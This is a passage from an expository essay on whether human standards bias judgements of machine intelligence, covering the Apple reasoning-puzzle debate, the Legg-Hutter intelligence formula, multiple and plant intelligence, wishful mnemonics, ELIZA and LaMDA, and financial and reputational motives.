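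Even then the conditions have to match. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins argued in *The Mismeasure of Ape Social Cognition* (2019) that they usually hadn't matched in studies comparing apes with children. Researchers had reported that human children outdo apes at social tasks such as understanding a pointing finger. The children came from Western families, had spent their lives among people who pointed at things, and were tested face to face by a member of their own species. The apes had often grown up in institutions, and a member of another species tested them, sometimes through cage mesh. Their lower scores could reflect their species, their upbringing or the procedure, and researchers can't tell which by comparing two groups that differ in all three. Heidi Lyn, Jamie Russell and Hopkins had found evidence that upbringing matters, since apes raised in close communication with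 humans understood pointing better than apes raised in ordinary captivity.

### People and language models on nested sentences

In 2023, the psychologist and AI researcher Andrew Lampinen applied the same criticism to a comparison of people and language models. The models are long obsolete, but the comparison is still the clearest example of a ranking that depended on unequal conditions.

The test used sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". To get both verbs right, a reader has to match "are" with "keys" and "holds" with "man", although other nouns are closer. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues gave such sentences to four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right and wrong forms of each verb. Without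 the words "near the cabinet", the largest version made almost no errors. With a three-word phrase like this added, all four versions did worse than chance on the inner verb in one condition, where its subject was singular and the nouns on either side were plural ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds"). Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so the plural nouns were systematically misleading the models.

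Lakretz and colleagues took this as a failure of recursion, the ability to handle a structure inside another of the same kind, which many linguists regard as central to human language. The human results came from the group's earlier study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), in which people read Italian sentences, whereas the GPT-2 models read English ones. People also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance.

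The larger difference, which Lampinen corrected, was that only the people had received instructions and practice. With a few examples in its prompt, his model matched or beat the human scores, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) likewise concludes that humans may need some experience of the task to do well on the most complex cases.

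The objection that the examples taught the model the skill instead of revealing it may also apply to the people's practice, in which case the original comparison was between a trained group and an untrained one. A better objection is that Lampinen used a much larger model than GPT-2, so size may account for part of the improvement over the 2021 results.

### The tower and the river

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which people on both sides of the debate still cite. They tested "reasoning models", language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and a program checked every move.

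The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

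Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. Reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and beyond that their success fell to about zero. They also wrote out less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution algorithm made no real difference. On the river crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus said the results strengthened his long-standing criticism.

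The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and was written mostly by Claude Opus. Its first main criticism was that Apple had marked the models down for failing river crossings that are impossible to solve, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Its second was that the models might have stopped because of limits on their output, since a full list of moves for a tall tower is very long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk tower, nearly all the answers were right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

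The charge about the river crossings was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the crossings with six or more pairs, and pointed out that the models had mostly failed from three pairs on, where a solution exists. The charge about length is weaker. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens leave room for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine, as is conceded in the reply. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The short program is a standard textbook exercise that had probably appeared many times in the models' training data, so writing it is poor evidence of reasoning.

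Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the two excuses separately on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. In a separate test, they used only river crossings that have a solution. The model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, because so few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs, so not all reasoning models share that failure.

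### Small errors over many moves

A sudden collapse on the tower looks like a sign that the model never understood the puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, build this into their method. They hypothesise that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually as puzzles get harder, and that pattern matching would collapse. But a simple calculation, using a formula they give themselves, casts doubt on this. If a solver gets each move right with probability p, its chance of getting L moves right in a row is

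P(success) = p^L

A solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time would complete the five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 73 percent of attempts, seven disks in 28 percent, eight in 8 percent and ten in about 0.003 percent. Its success rate falls, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports evidence that this is roughly what happens. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk tower with the disks labelled in random order, so a memorised solution would not help. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve expected if small errors accumulate. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the Apple study Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before the fiftieth with 12, and it managed only about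 four moves of the river crossing.

If small errors are the trouble, catching them should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the 20-disk tower into its 1,048,575 single moves and gave each move to a fresh copy of a fairly small model. They sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by a fixed number of votes, k, and discarded answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move, the right move wins with probability

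pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99 percent chance of being right and a move needs a lead of four votes to win, the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions. The system finished the tower without an error. Some of the credit arguably belongs to the researchers, who decided how to divide the task. However, voting only helps if the model is already right more often than wrong, so it can't give a model the ability to choose the next move if the model has none.

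Newer models still fail, but at harder levels. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues published tests of six models on nine puzzles. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of the tower puzzle. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved logic problems up to the sixth level, at least two levels beyond where most of the others failed. The checking program rejected any answer in the wrong format, so some of these failures may be formatting errors. Letting models run code makes a much bigger difference. On a different task with long chains of steps, *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that the leading models Opus 4.8 and Sol 5.6 were nearly perfect at a depth of 255 with tools and almost never right without them. Tools also helped small non-reasoning models, though their accuracy still fell as the chains grew longer.

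Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. That is a fair reason to test models without tools. But the study reported no scores for people, and few people could dictate 1,023 moves without a mistake if they had no disks to move. Anyone who concludes from the collapse that models can't reason as humans do is comparing them with Buckner's idealised human.

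### Can a defender excuse every failure?

A critic could reply that this makes claims of machine competence impossible to refute, because if competence is what a system can do under ideal conditions, a defender can always say that the conditions weren't ideal. By that reasoning, even a pocket calculator might be able to write good poetry if someone prompted it properly.

Millière and Rathkopf can answer this because, on their account, calling something an auxiliary factor is a claim about causes, which can be false. The factor must actually lower performance, and it must be separate from the ability in question. To test an excuse, researchers can remove the factor, leave the ability unchanged, and see whether performance recovers. The excuse about impossible river crossings passes this test, but the one about output length fails, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro at around eight disks. No known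 excuse for the calculator would pass.

The excuse about tools is harder to judge. Performance does recover with code, but Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out the steps as part of reasoning, while Lawsen regards listing the moves as typing, which is separate from reasoning. More experiments won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what "reasoning" covers.

The same difficulty came up over analogies between strings of letters. Taylor Webb and colleagues had found that language models matched or beat the average person at them. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' performance fell. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version required counting positions, which the models did badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code to count, and it did well. Millière and Rathkopf note that people also have to keep track of positions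 in the shuffled alphabet, but can look back at it on the page, so this may be harder for the model. Webb's group did what the critic asks, though one could still argue that keeping track of an order is part of seeing the analogy.

Researchers can sometimes avoid such arguments by looking inside a model, as Nanda's group did, and finding both the general method and whatever interferes with it. However, they may find a structure that looks right but contributes little to what the network does. Explanations that discount a machine's successes also need testing. Saying that a machine has memorised the answers is a claim about what caused its success, and researchers can test it by shuffling the labels on the disks.

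### Measuring intelligence without a human yardstick

One argument for judging machines by human standards is that humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and the models learned from human writing. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities. Following the philosopher Ali Boyle, they treat these as a template for the search, which researchers can revise as they learn what machines do. The danger is that researchers will treat the template as a requirement. Gilestro points out that octopuses impress us partly because they can open jars, while a fish may have a remarkable memory for a large three-dimensional territory that no test of this sort would detect. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) count a body among the ingredients of the highest achievements of intelligence, but they arrived at their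 list by considering human achievements such as symphonies and scientific theories.

The most serious attempt to do without the human template is a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) measures the environment's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments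 more weight, with each extra bit halving the weight. The agent's intelligence, Υ(π), is the weighted sum of its expected rewards over all the environments in E, and is defined without reference to human beings.

It has a practical problem, which is that no procedure can work out K for every environment, so one can only approximate the score. The deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose one agent succeeds only in mazes and another only at chess. On one computer the shortest maze program takes 10 bits and the shortest chess program 20, so mazes count 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much and the first agent is far more intelligent. Another computer has chess built in as a basic instruction, its figures are the other way round, and so is the ranking. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference matters.)

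Mathematicians often set this problem aside, because switching machines changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. In this formula, however, that amount is in the exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any agent a computer can run will score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Someone has to choose the machine, and the natural way to reject a perverse choice is to notice that it ranks a thermostat above a person, which again relies on a human standard.

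Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Yann LeCun, question the human standard itself. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence isn't general in any meaningful way. Evolution made us good at what our survival required, such as moving about and planning, and we think our intelligence is general because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever. Ordinary computers beat him easily, so on their view people are bad at chess and Carlsen is good only compared with other people.

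Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment. They hold that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within those limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

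They are right about the fraction, but the point is weaker than it sounds, because every finite system handles only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and some still handle far more than others. They also reject Legg and Hutter's measure as unachievable, citing the "no free lunch" theorem that no method beats any other on average across all problems. However, that theorem weights all problems equally, unlike Legg and Hutter's formula.

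Their argument does count against experts who define generality as the human range of abilities, whether those experts deny or claim that machines have reached it. Their replacement, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is the capacity to learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and to fill gaps in what humans can do. This definition still uses human performance as its benchmark, and people would presumably decide which tasks are important.

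## The view that experts are too generous with the word intelligent

Experts who stop using humans as the standard risk calling too many things intelligent. Some critics think this has already happened. They attribute it partly to experts who want many kinds of mind to count as intelligent, often for moral reasons, and partly to people who build or pay for a machine and want that machine to count.

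### Why the word matters so much

The moral reasons come from how people have used claims about mental ability to justify power over others, a history that *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) traces. Aristotle held that people who lack reason are slaves by nature, and he ranked men above women and humans above animals on the same basis. Medieval Europe cared more about piety and royal descent, but Aristotle's argument became popular again in the seventeenth century, when colonial powers wanted to justify taking other people's land. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", taught that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that they should be discouraged from having children.

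In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet designed an intelligence test to find children who needed special teaching. American psychologists in the eugenics movement turned it into a way of ranking everybody, and during the First World War they tested 1.75 million army recruits. In 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank races, with "Nordic" people at the top. He later admitted that his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to immigration laws that kept out many Jews from central and eastern Europe just as the Nazis were gaining strength.

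This history explains why a decent person might hesitate to say that some group or creature lacks intelligence. That person could change what counts as intelligent, so that the word covers those it used to exclude, or could keep the word's meaning and stop treating intelligence as a measure of worth. Cave does not think the history discredits all intelligence testing, and he takes no side on the science.

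### Gardner's seven intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner extended the word "intelligence" to more human abilities. In the 1970s he worked on a hospital ward for people with brain damage and studied children's development. Some patients had lost much of their language but could still find their way around the hospital or learn a new tune. Among the children, skill at music did not predict skill at mathematics. In his 1983 book *Frames of Mind* he concluded that people have seven fairly independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, spatial, bodily, and two that concern understanding other people and oneself. He complained that most writing about intelligence covers only the first two.

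In *Multiple Intelligences*, Gardner (2011) is "quite confident" that a book called "Seven Talents" would have attracted less attention. In a speech that year in Madrid, *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences* (Gardner, 2011), he described choosing the word "intelligences" as a "lexical gamble" on a prestigious term, but said he could not remember how or why he chose it. He denies a colleague's suggestion that he wanted to "slay IQ". However, he had been a serious pianist and had an early ambition to find a place for the arts in academic psychology, which is the kind of motive critics suspect. He also had the evidence from the hospital, and nobody, including Gardner, can now say how much the ambition and the evidence each contributed to his choice of word.

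Education Week (1995) reported that psychologists were still arguing, more than ten years after the book appeared, about whether musical intelligence is simply a talent. Evidence from the hospital patients can't settle this, because both sides accept that a person can lose speech and keep melody. The claim that the intelligences are independent is easier to test, and Gardner concedes that his critics had a valid point in saying that devising the tests was up to him. He mostly declined, partly because of the cost and partly because he did not want schools to label a child "musically smart but spatially dumb". Many researchers now class the theory as a neuromyth, a popular but unscientific belief about the brain, according to *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*.

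Adding more intelligences did not end ranking. In the early 1990s, Gardner learned that an Australian school programme inspired by his theory claimed that each racial and ethnic group had its own intellectual profile. He called this nonsense on television, and the authorities soon dropped the programme.

### Flatworms and plants

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, applies the word "intelligent" far beyond human beings. He works in "diverse intelligence", a field whose researchers look for problem-solving in cells, tissues and organisms without brains. *Collective intelligence* explains that they often use the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence as a degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means.

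*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which sets out Levin's framework, describes what happens to flatworms in barium, which blocks channels their cells need. The worm loses its head, then grows a new one that can withstand barium, by turning a very small number of genes up or down. Flatworms had not evolved to cope with barium, so Levin treats this as solving a new problem, with gene activity taking the place of movement. In *Bioelectric networks* he writes that when we estimate another being's IQ we are in effect "taking an IQ test ourselves", since we can easily miss intelligence of an unfamiliar kind. We might be impressed by our livers, for example, if we could taste the chemistry of our own blood.

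A sceptic could accept the experiment but call the result chemical regulation. Levin answers that words like "machine" and "mind" are tools for dealing with a system, and that scientists should judge them by how well they work. This is a reasonable standard for a laboratory, and a biologist who thinks of tissue as pursuing a goal may well find better treatments. But it makes intelligence depend partly on what the observer finds useful, and an engineer may find it useful to think of a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm.

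In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin is open about his moral aims. He describes the goal of the field as "fundamentally ethical and spiritual" and asks people to extend their compassion to unfamiliar beings. He thinks his opponents are afraid that their own intelligence will be worth less if too many others have it. He doubts that anyone thinks this consciously, which makes the charge very hard to test. Turing made much the same charge against intellectuals, and neither he nor Levin offers measurements to support it.

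Botanists have had an angrier version of this argument. In 2007, 36 biologists from 33 institutions signed a critique of "plant neurobiology", a new field whose founders described plants in terms taken from the study of animals. In *Plant “intelligence” changes nothing*, Robinson, Draguhn and Taiz (2020) see no solid evidence that plants have neurons, a memory or the equivalent of a brain, or that they feel pain. They allow that plants are intelligent only in the loose sense in which phones are smart. Ecologists use a plant's "strategy" as shorthand for behaviour that natural selection has shaped. The critics also complain, in *Debunking a myth*, that many proponents use the same arguments for plant intelligence as for plant consciousness.

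Some critics also think that proponents of plant intelligence or consciousness are too eager for it to be true. *Don't jump the gun quite yet* (Calvo, Raja and Segundo-Ortin, 2024), which defends the research, quotes earlier opponents who warned of the "romantic appeal" of conscious plants and called plant neurobiologists "serial speculationists". Sharon Kingsland and Lincoln Taiz offer more specific evidence. They checked the quotations that proponents use and found a sentence about intelligence wrongly attributed to Charles Darwin in a 2014 book and again in a 2020 article, which gave *The Descent of Man* as the source. Calvo and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the article, accept that the quotation is fake. One would expect people who want something to be true to keep repeating an error that supports it, but careless people with no such wish also copy quotations.

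Calvo and colleagues reply that Kingsland and Taiz are selective too, because they ignored a published answer to the charge of anthropomorphism. Anthony Trewavas, whose book contained the false quotation, says in *Plant intelligence dux* that the critics' exaggeration and emotion reveal their real reason for objecting.

The plant scientist Peter Nick introduced the latest round of the dispute in a journal that had hosted an earlier round four years before. In *Understanding otherness*, Nick (2025) asks whether anyone had run experiments since then to test either position, and answers with "a clear no". The two sides had mostly written about terminology and each other. He suggests that they define their terms and then test for particular abilities, such as learning from experience or anticipating a challenge. Even the existing experiments on learning in plants still need replication, according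 to *Plant cognition after Darwin*. Nick adds that plants keep their dignity even if nobody describes them in human terms, so people who care about plants don't need to win the argument about the word "intelligent".

### What the wish could do to judgements of machines

An AI expert who wants diverse minds to count might reach any of three conclusions about machines.

The most obvious effect of lowering the threshold for intelligence is that machines meet it. If a flatworm that adjusts its genes is intelligent in James's sense, then so is a language model that gets an error message, works out what went wrong and tries another approach. Legg and Hutter's formula is similarly inclusive, because any agent that earns some reward gets some score. But someone who wants to know whether a machine's abilities compare with a person's learns very little from hearing that it meets a standard that a flatworm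 can also meet. Levin does not use his framework to promote language models. He has called it premature to say where any particular AI belongs among possible minds, and has described the systems of the time as "meager".

A second expert might refuse to rank minds at all. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay on his site The Technium that intelligence has many dimensions, "so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept". *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, found his case unconvincing. An expert who agrees with Kelly will not say that a machine has reached or passed the human level, however much it can do, and so will sound like a sceptic on that question even if they are generous with the word "intelligent".

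Or an expert may call only living things intelligent. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* describes biology's "biogenic" approach, which defines cognition as an organism's ability to take in information and act so as to improve its chances of survival. This definition includes a single cell but excludes Claude, which has no metabolism to maintain. Gardner defines an intelligence as a "biopsychological potential" to process information, which, read literally, also excludes every machine, although people rarely mention this. The anthropologist Christine Webb, a critic of the belief in human superiority, told Big Think that people who are really interested in intelligence might learn from mosses, which have lasted for hundreds of millions of years by creating environments in which other species thrive. She worries that AI research concentrates on the human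 kind of intelligence and neglects the damage that humans do. Levin disagrees with the biological restriction and asks why only evolution should ever be able to make minds.

An expert who wants unfamiliar minds to be recognised could answer yes, answer no or refuse to answer, so nobody can infer the wish from the verdict. The idea that this wish affects AI experts' judgements is a conjecture. Gardner and Levin show that some scientists have moral or personal reasons to use the word broadly, but Gardner was writing about people and Levin mostly about living tissue. To test the conjecture, a researcher could measure how strongly AI experts hold the wish, then give them all the same evidence about a machine and ask whether it is intelligent. It would help to include a question that the wish should not affect, such as whether the machine's code runs. If the experts with the strongest wish were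 more generous about intelligence but not about the code, the explanation would begin to look plausible.

### Arguments against a single scale

An expert can also reject rankings of minds because of an argument, without any such wish. Three versions of the argument need to be considered separately from the motive, because a critic cannot refute them by pointing to an expert's sympathies.

Alison Gopnik bases her version of the argument on child development. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with one another. Young children's minds change fast, so they learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. She thinks the same is true of machines. If she is right, improving a machine in one respect may make it worse in another, and there is no single quantity called general intelligence for engineers to increase.

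In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane says that we use "intelligent" to evaluate how well someone thinks or acts, much as we use "moral" and "rational". We also call people intelligent when they are poor at logic but very perceptive about others. Scientists can study human cognitive capacities, but Crane thinks there is no further thing, intelligence itself, for them to discover and build into a computer. He concludes that no scale could rank people, machines and bacteria, and that superintelligence is therefore an empty idea. He argues separately that machines have no minds, because a mind needs a single point of view and a model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once doesn't have one.

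Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give the most detailed version of this view. Like Legg and Hutter, they take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they see no neutral way to list or weight these goals and environments. They call typical human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning superhuman at some things, below human level at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make.

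A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose a machine scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at housework, and a person scores 40 and 70. If mathematics has weight w and housework has weight 1 − w, their totals are

machine: 90w + 30(1 − w) = 30 + 60w

person: 40w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 30w

The machine ranks above the person if the weight w is more than 4/9, or about 44 percent, and below the person if w is less. We can't work out the right weight from mathematics or housework.

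Suppose the machine improves at housework until it scores 75. It is then better than the person at both tasks, so it has the higher total whatever the weights. This is a problem for Kelly and Crane, because even if intelligence has no single scale, "smarter than humans" still has a clear meaning for a machine that is better at everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in nearly this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a machine may never exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it unlikely, because a system built so differently from us will probably always have weaknesses where we have strengths. But that prediction doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. Crane's point that the concept is evaluative doesn't rule out comparisons either, since "healthy" is also evaluative and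 a marathon runner is plainly healthier than a patient in intensive care.

Another objection is that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, so a single number summarises their performance better than the argument suggests. Psychologists call the common factor g. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out, however, that although one underlying ability could explain this pattern, other causes could too. Good schooling, for instance, might improve many skills at once. The pattern also need not hold in machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models had already scored above the human average on IQ tests by 2024, when nobody could reasonably have inferred that the models had all the other abilities that go with a high score in a person.

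Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn enthusiasts against inferring broad ability from one excellent result, and sceptics against inferring its absence from one ridiculous failure. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that such programs had learned nothing about the objects. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. People misjudge optical illusions just as reliably, which nobody takes as a sign that they lack general intelligence.

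Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument removes one bad reason for denying that a machine is intelligent and one bad reason for asserting it, so it does not make them generous with the word. They do have moral interests, and they hope that a wider view of intelligence will help people recognise the capacities of other beings. But they also warn that a strange intelligence may have high ability without sentience or the other properties that make us care about a person, so calling a machine intelligent may settle little about how to treat it.

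### Programs with flattering names

People who build machines have their own reasons to be generous with the word "intelligent". In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer might call the main loop "UNDERSTAND" and then feel that the program understood something. He "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", McDermott wrote. Melanie Mitchell later revived McDermott's term for this mistake, "wishful mnemonics", and *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes the quotation from her.

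McDermott proposed testing a program by replacing its suggestive names with meaningless ones and seeing whether it is still impressive. The programmer should call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples. A program of that period might have stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If the second label becomes G1073, the program works as before, but the link "looks much more dubious", because the knowledge had been in the mind of the English-speaking reader.

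McDermott's criticism came from inside the field and was fairly affectionate. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability". As Ireson-Paine notes, McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes himself. He ended by expressing his faith that other fields had equally bad faults. In his explanation, a programmer who has spent months trying to make a machine understand stories will naturally name its parts after what they are supposed to do, without any greed or dishonesty.

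The test needs some adapting for a language model, since no programmer writes an "UNDERSTAND" loop into one. The suggestive words are now the ones researchers use for what the model does, such as "reasons" when it writes out steps before an answer and "hallucinates" when it states a falsehood. Someone who follows McDermott would call the steps "intermediate text" and ask what evidence remains that they are reasoning. There might be plenty. For example, a researcher could test whether the steps affect the answer by altering one and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

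Claims about performance pass the test much more easily than claims about process. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if Anthropic had named its model G0034, because a program checked every line and the author's name played no part in the check. McDermott's complaint is therefore weaker against people who call today's models intelligent in the performance sense than it was against his colleagues in 1976, whose programs could do very little. It still applies to anyone who treats the word "reasoning" as evidence that a model succeeds by the right kind of inner workings.

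### ELIZA and LaMDA

Conversation makes this mistake easier. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. If someone typed that their boyfriend had made them come to the session, ELIZA asked whether he had. Weizenbaum was alarmed that people soon credited the program with understanding, even when they knew how it worked. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. Douglas Hofstadter's example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude.

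Not everybody accepts Weizenbaum's account of his users. His daughter Miriam found his story about his secretary, who wanted to talk to ELIZA, arrogant. She thought the secretary had needed an outlet for her feelings and that her father mistook this for stupidity. The sociologist Sherry Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, to keep up the illusion. Such a user sees mostly good answers and could form a high opinion of the program without misjudging the answers themselves.

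Weizenbaum also fits poorly with the theory that inventors overrate their own machines. He became one of the fiercest critics of AI, and John McCarthy accused him of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude.

In the best-known recent case, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient and deserved to be treated as an employee. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) suggest that the way he questioned LaMDA confirmed what he already believed. In one exchange, he told it he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true.

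A yes to that question is very weak evidence of sentience. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will tend to go along with what the other speaker assumes, so it would probably answer yes whether or not it was sentient. Lemoine needed a question that a sentient model would answer differently from a non-sentient one. He could at least have asked, in the same friendly tone, whether LaMDA would like people to know that it was *not* sentient. If it had said yes again, he would have learned that it tended to agree with what he suggested.

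Reinecke and colleagues think that this cycle, in which a belief shapes the questions and the answers strengthen the belief, may also affect experts. Lemoine's claim was about sentience, but an expert judging a model's intelligence could just as easily steer it towards its strengths, and a hostile expert could steer it towards its weaknesses. One engineer's experience doesn't show how common this is. Being an engineer at Google evidently did not protect Lemoine, though he had no obvious financial interest in believing that LaMDA was sentient.

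### Money and reputation

Companies that sell AI have an interest in its reputation. Gopnik called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it was training a model that would bring it to the next level of capabilities on the "path to AGI". A year earlier, researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, had reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Cave notices a more general tendency to exaggerate what intelligence achieves. In 2015 some 8,000 people, including Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, signed an open letter with the claim that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Even Galton had thought that achievement also required zeal and hard work. If people believed that intelligence was the source of everything good, companies that sold it could charge very high prices.

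People with a financial interest in AI don't always gain by saying that a machine is already intelligent. A company that raises money to build AGI may prefer to say that AGI is still a little way off. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived. The levels of AGI that Google DeepMind's researchers proposed in 2023 are a useful check for bias, because the researchers had to grade their own company's product. They put Gemini, along with ChatGPT, at "emerging AGI", the lowest level above no AI at all. Their criteria didn't specify which tasks to use, which left enough room for judgement that a researcher who wanted to flatter Google could have rated Gemini higher.

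Researchers also have their academic standing at stake. The term AGI became popular around 2000 among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was in effect "a pejorative", because it divided people into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games and other limited problems. A researcher who has spent twenty years working on AGI has reason to hope that the result deserves the name, even without a financial interest in it.

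Prominent sceptics have a similar personal stake. Gary Marcus has criticised language models for years in columns and interviews, and people read him partly because he is a critic. If he decided that the models were intelligent, he would have to tell a large audience that he had been wrong on the subject he is best known for. Sceptics have far less money at stake than people at OpenAI or Google, but a public reputation may matter to a scholar as much as a salary, and it is harder to replace.

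None of this measures how much such interests change anyone's opinion. People often choose an employer because of what they already believe, so a difference between the views of company researchers and academics would not show that salaries caused the difference. Tracking whether the same experts change their standards for intelligence when they join or leave AI companies would be more informative.

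## The view that a charge of bias does not settle the question

If researchers could measure exactly how far pride or money moves each expert, they would still learn nothing new about the machines. Geoffrey Jefferson had political and religious motives for denying in 1949 that machines could think, but he was right about the machines of that time. When Chen and his co-authors accused their opponents of anthropocentric bias in 2026, several people who replied objected to the accusation. They thought they had reasons for their doubts, and that naming a motive did not answer those reasons.

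### What a bad cause does to a belief

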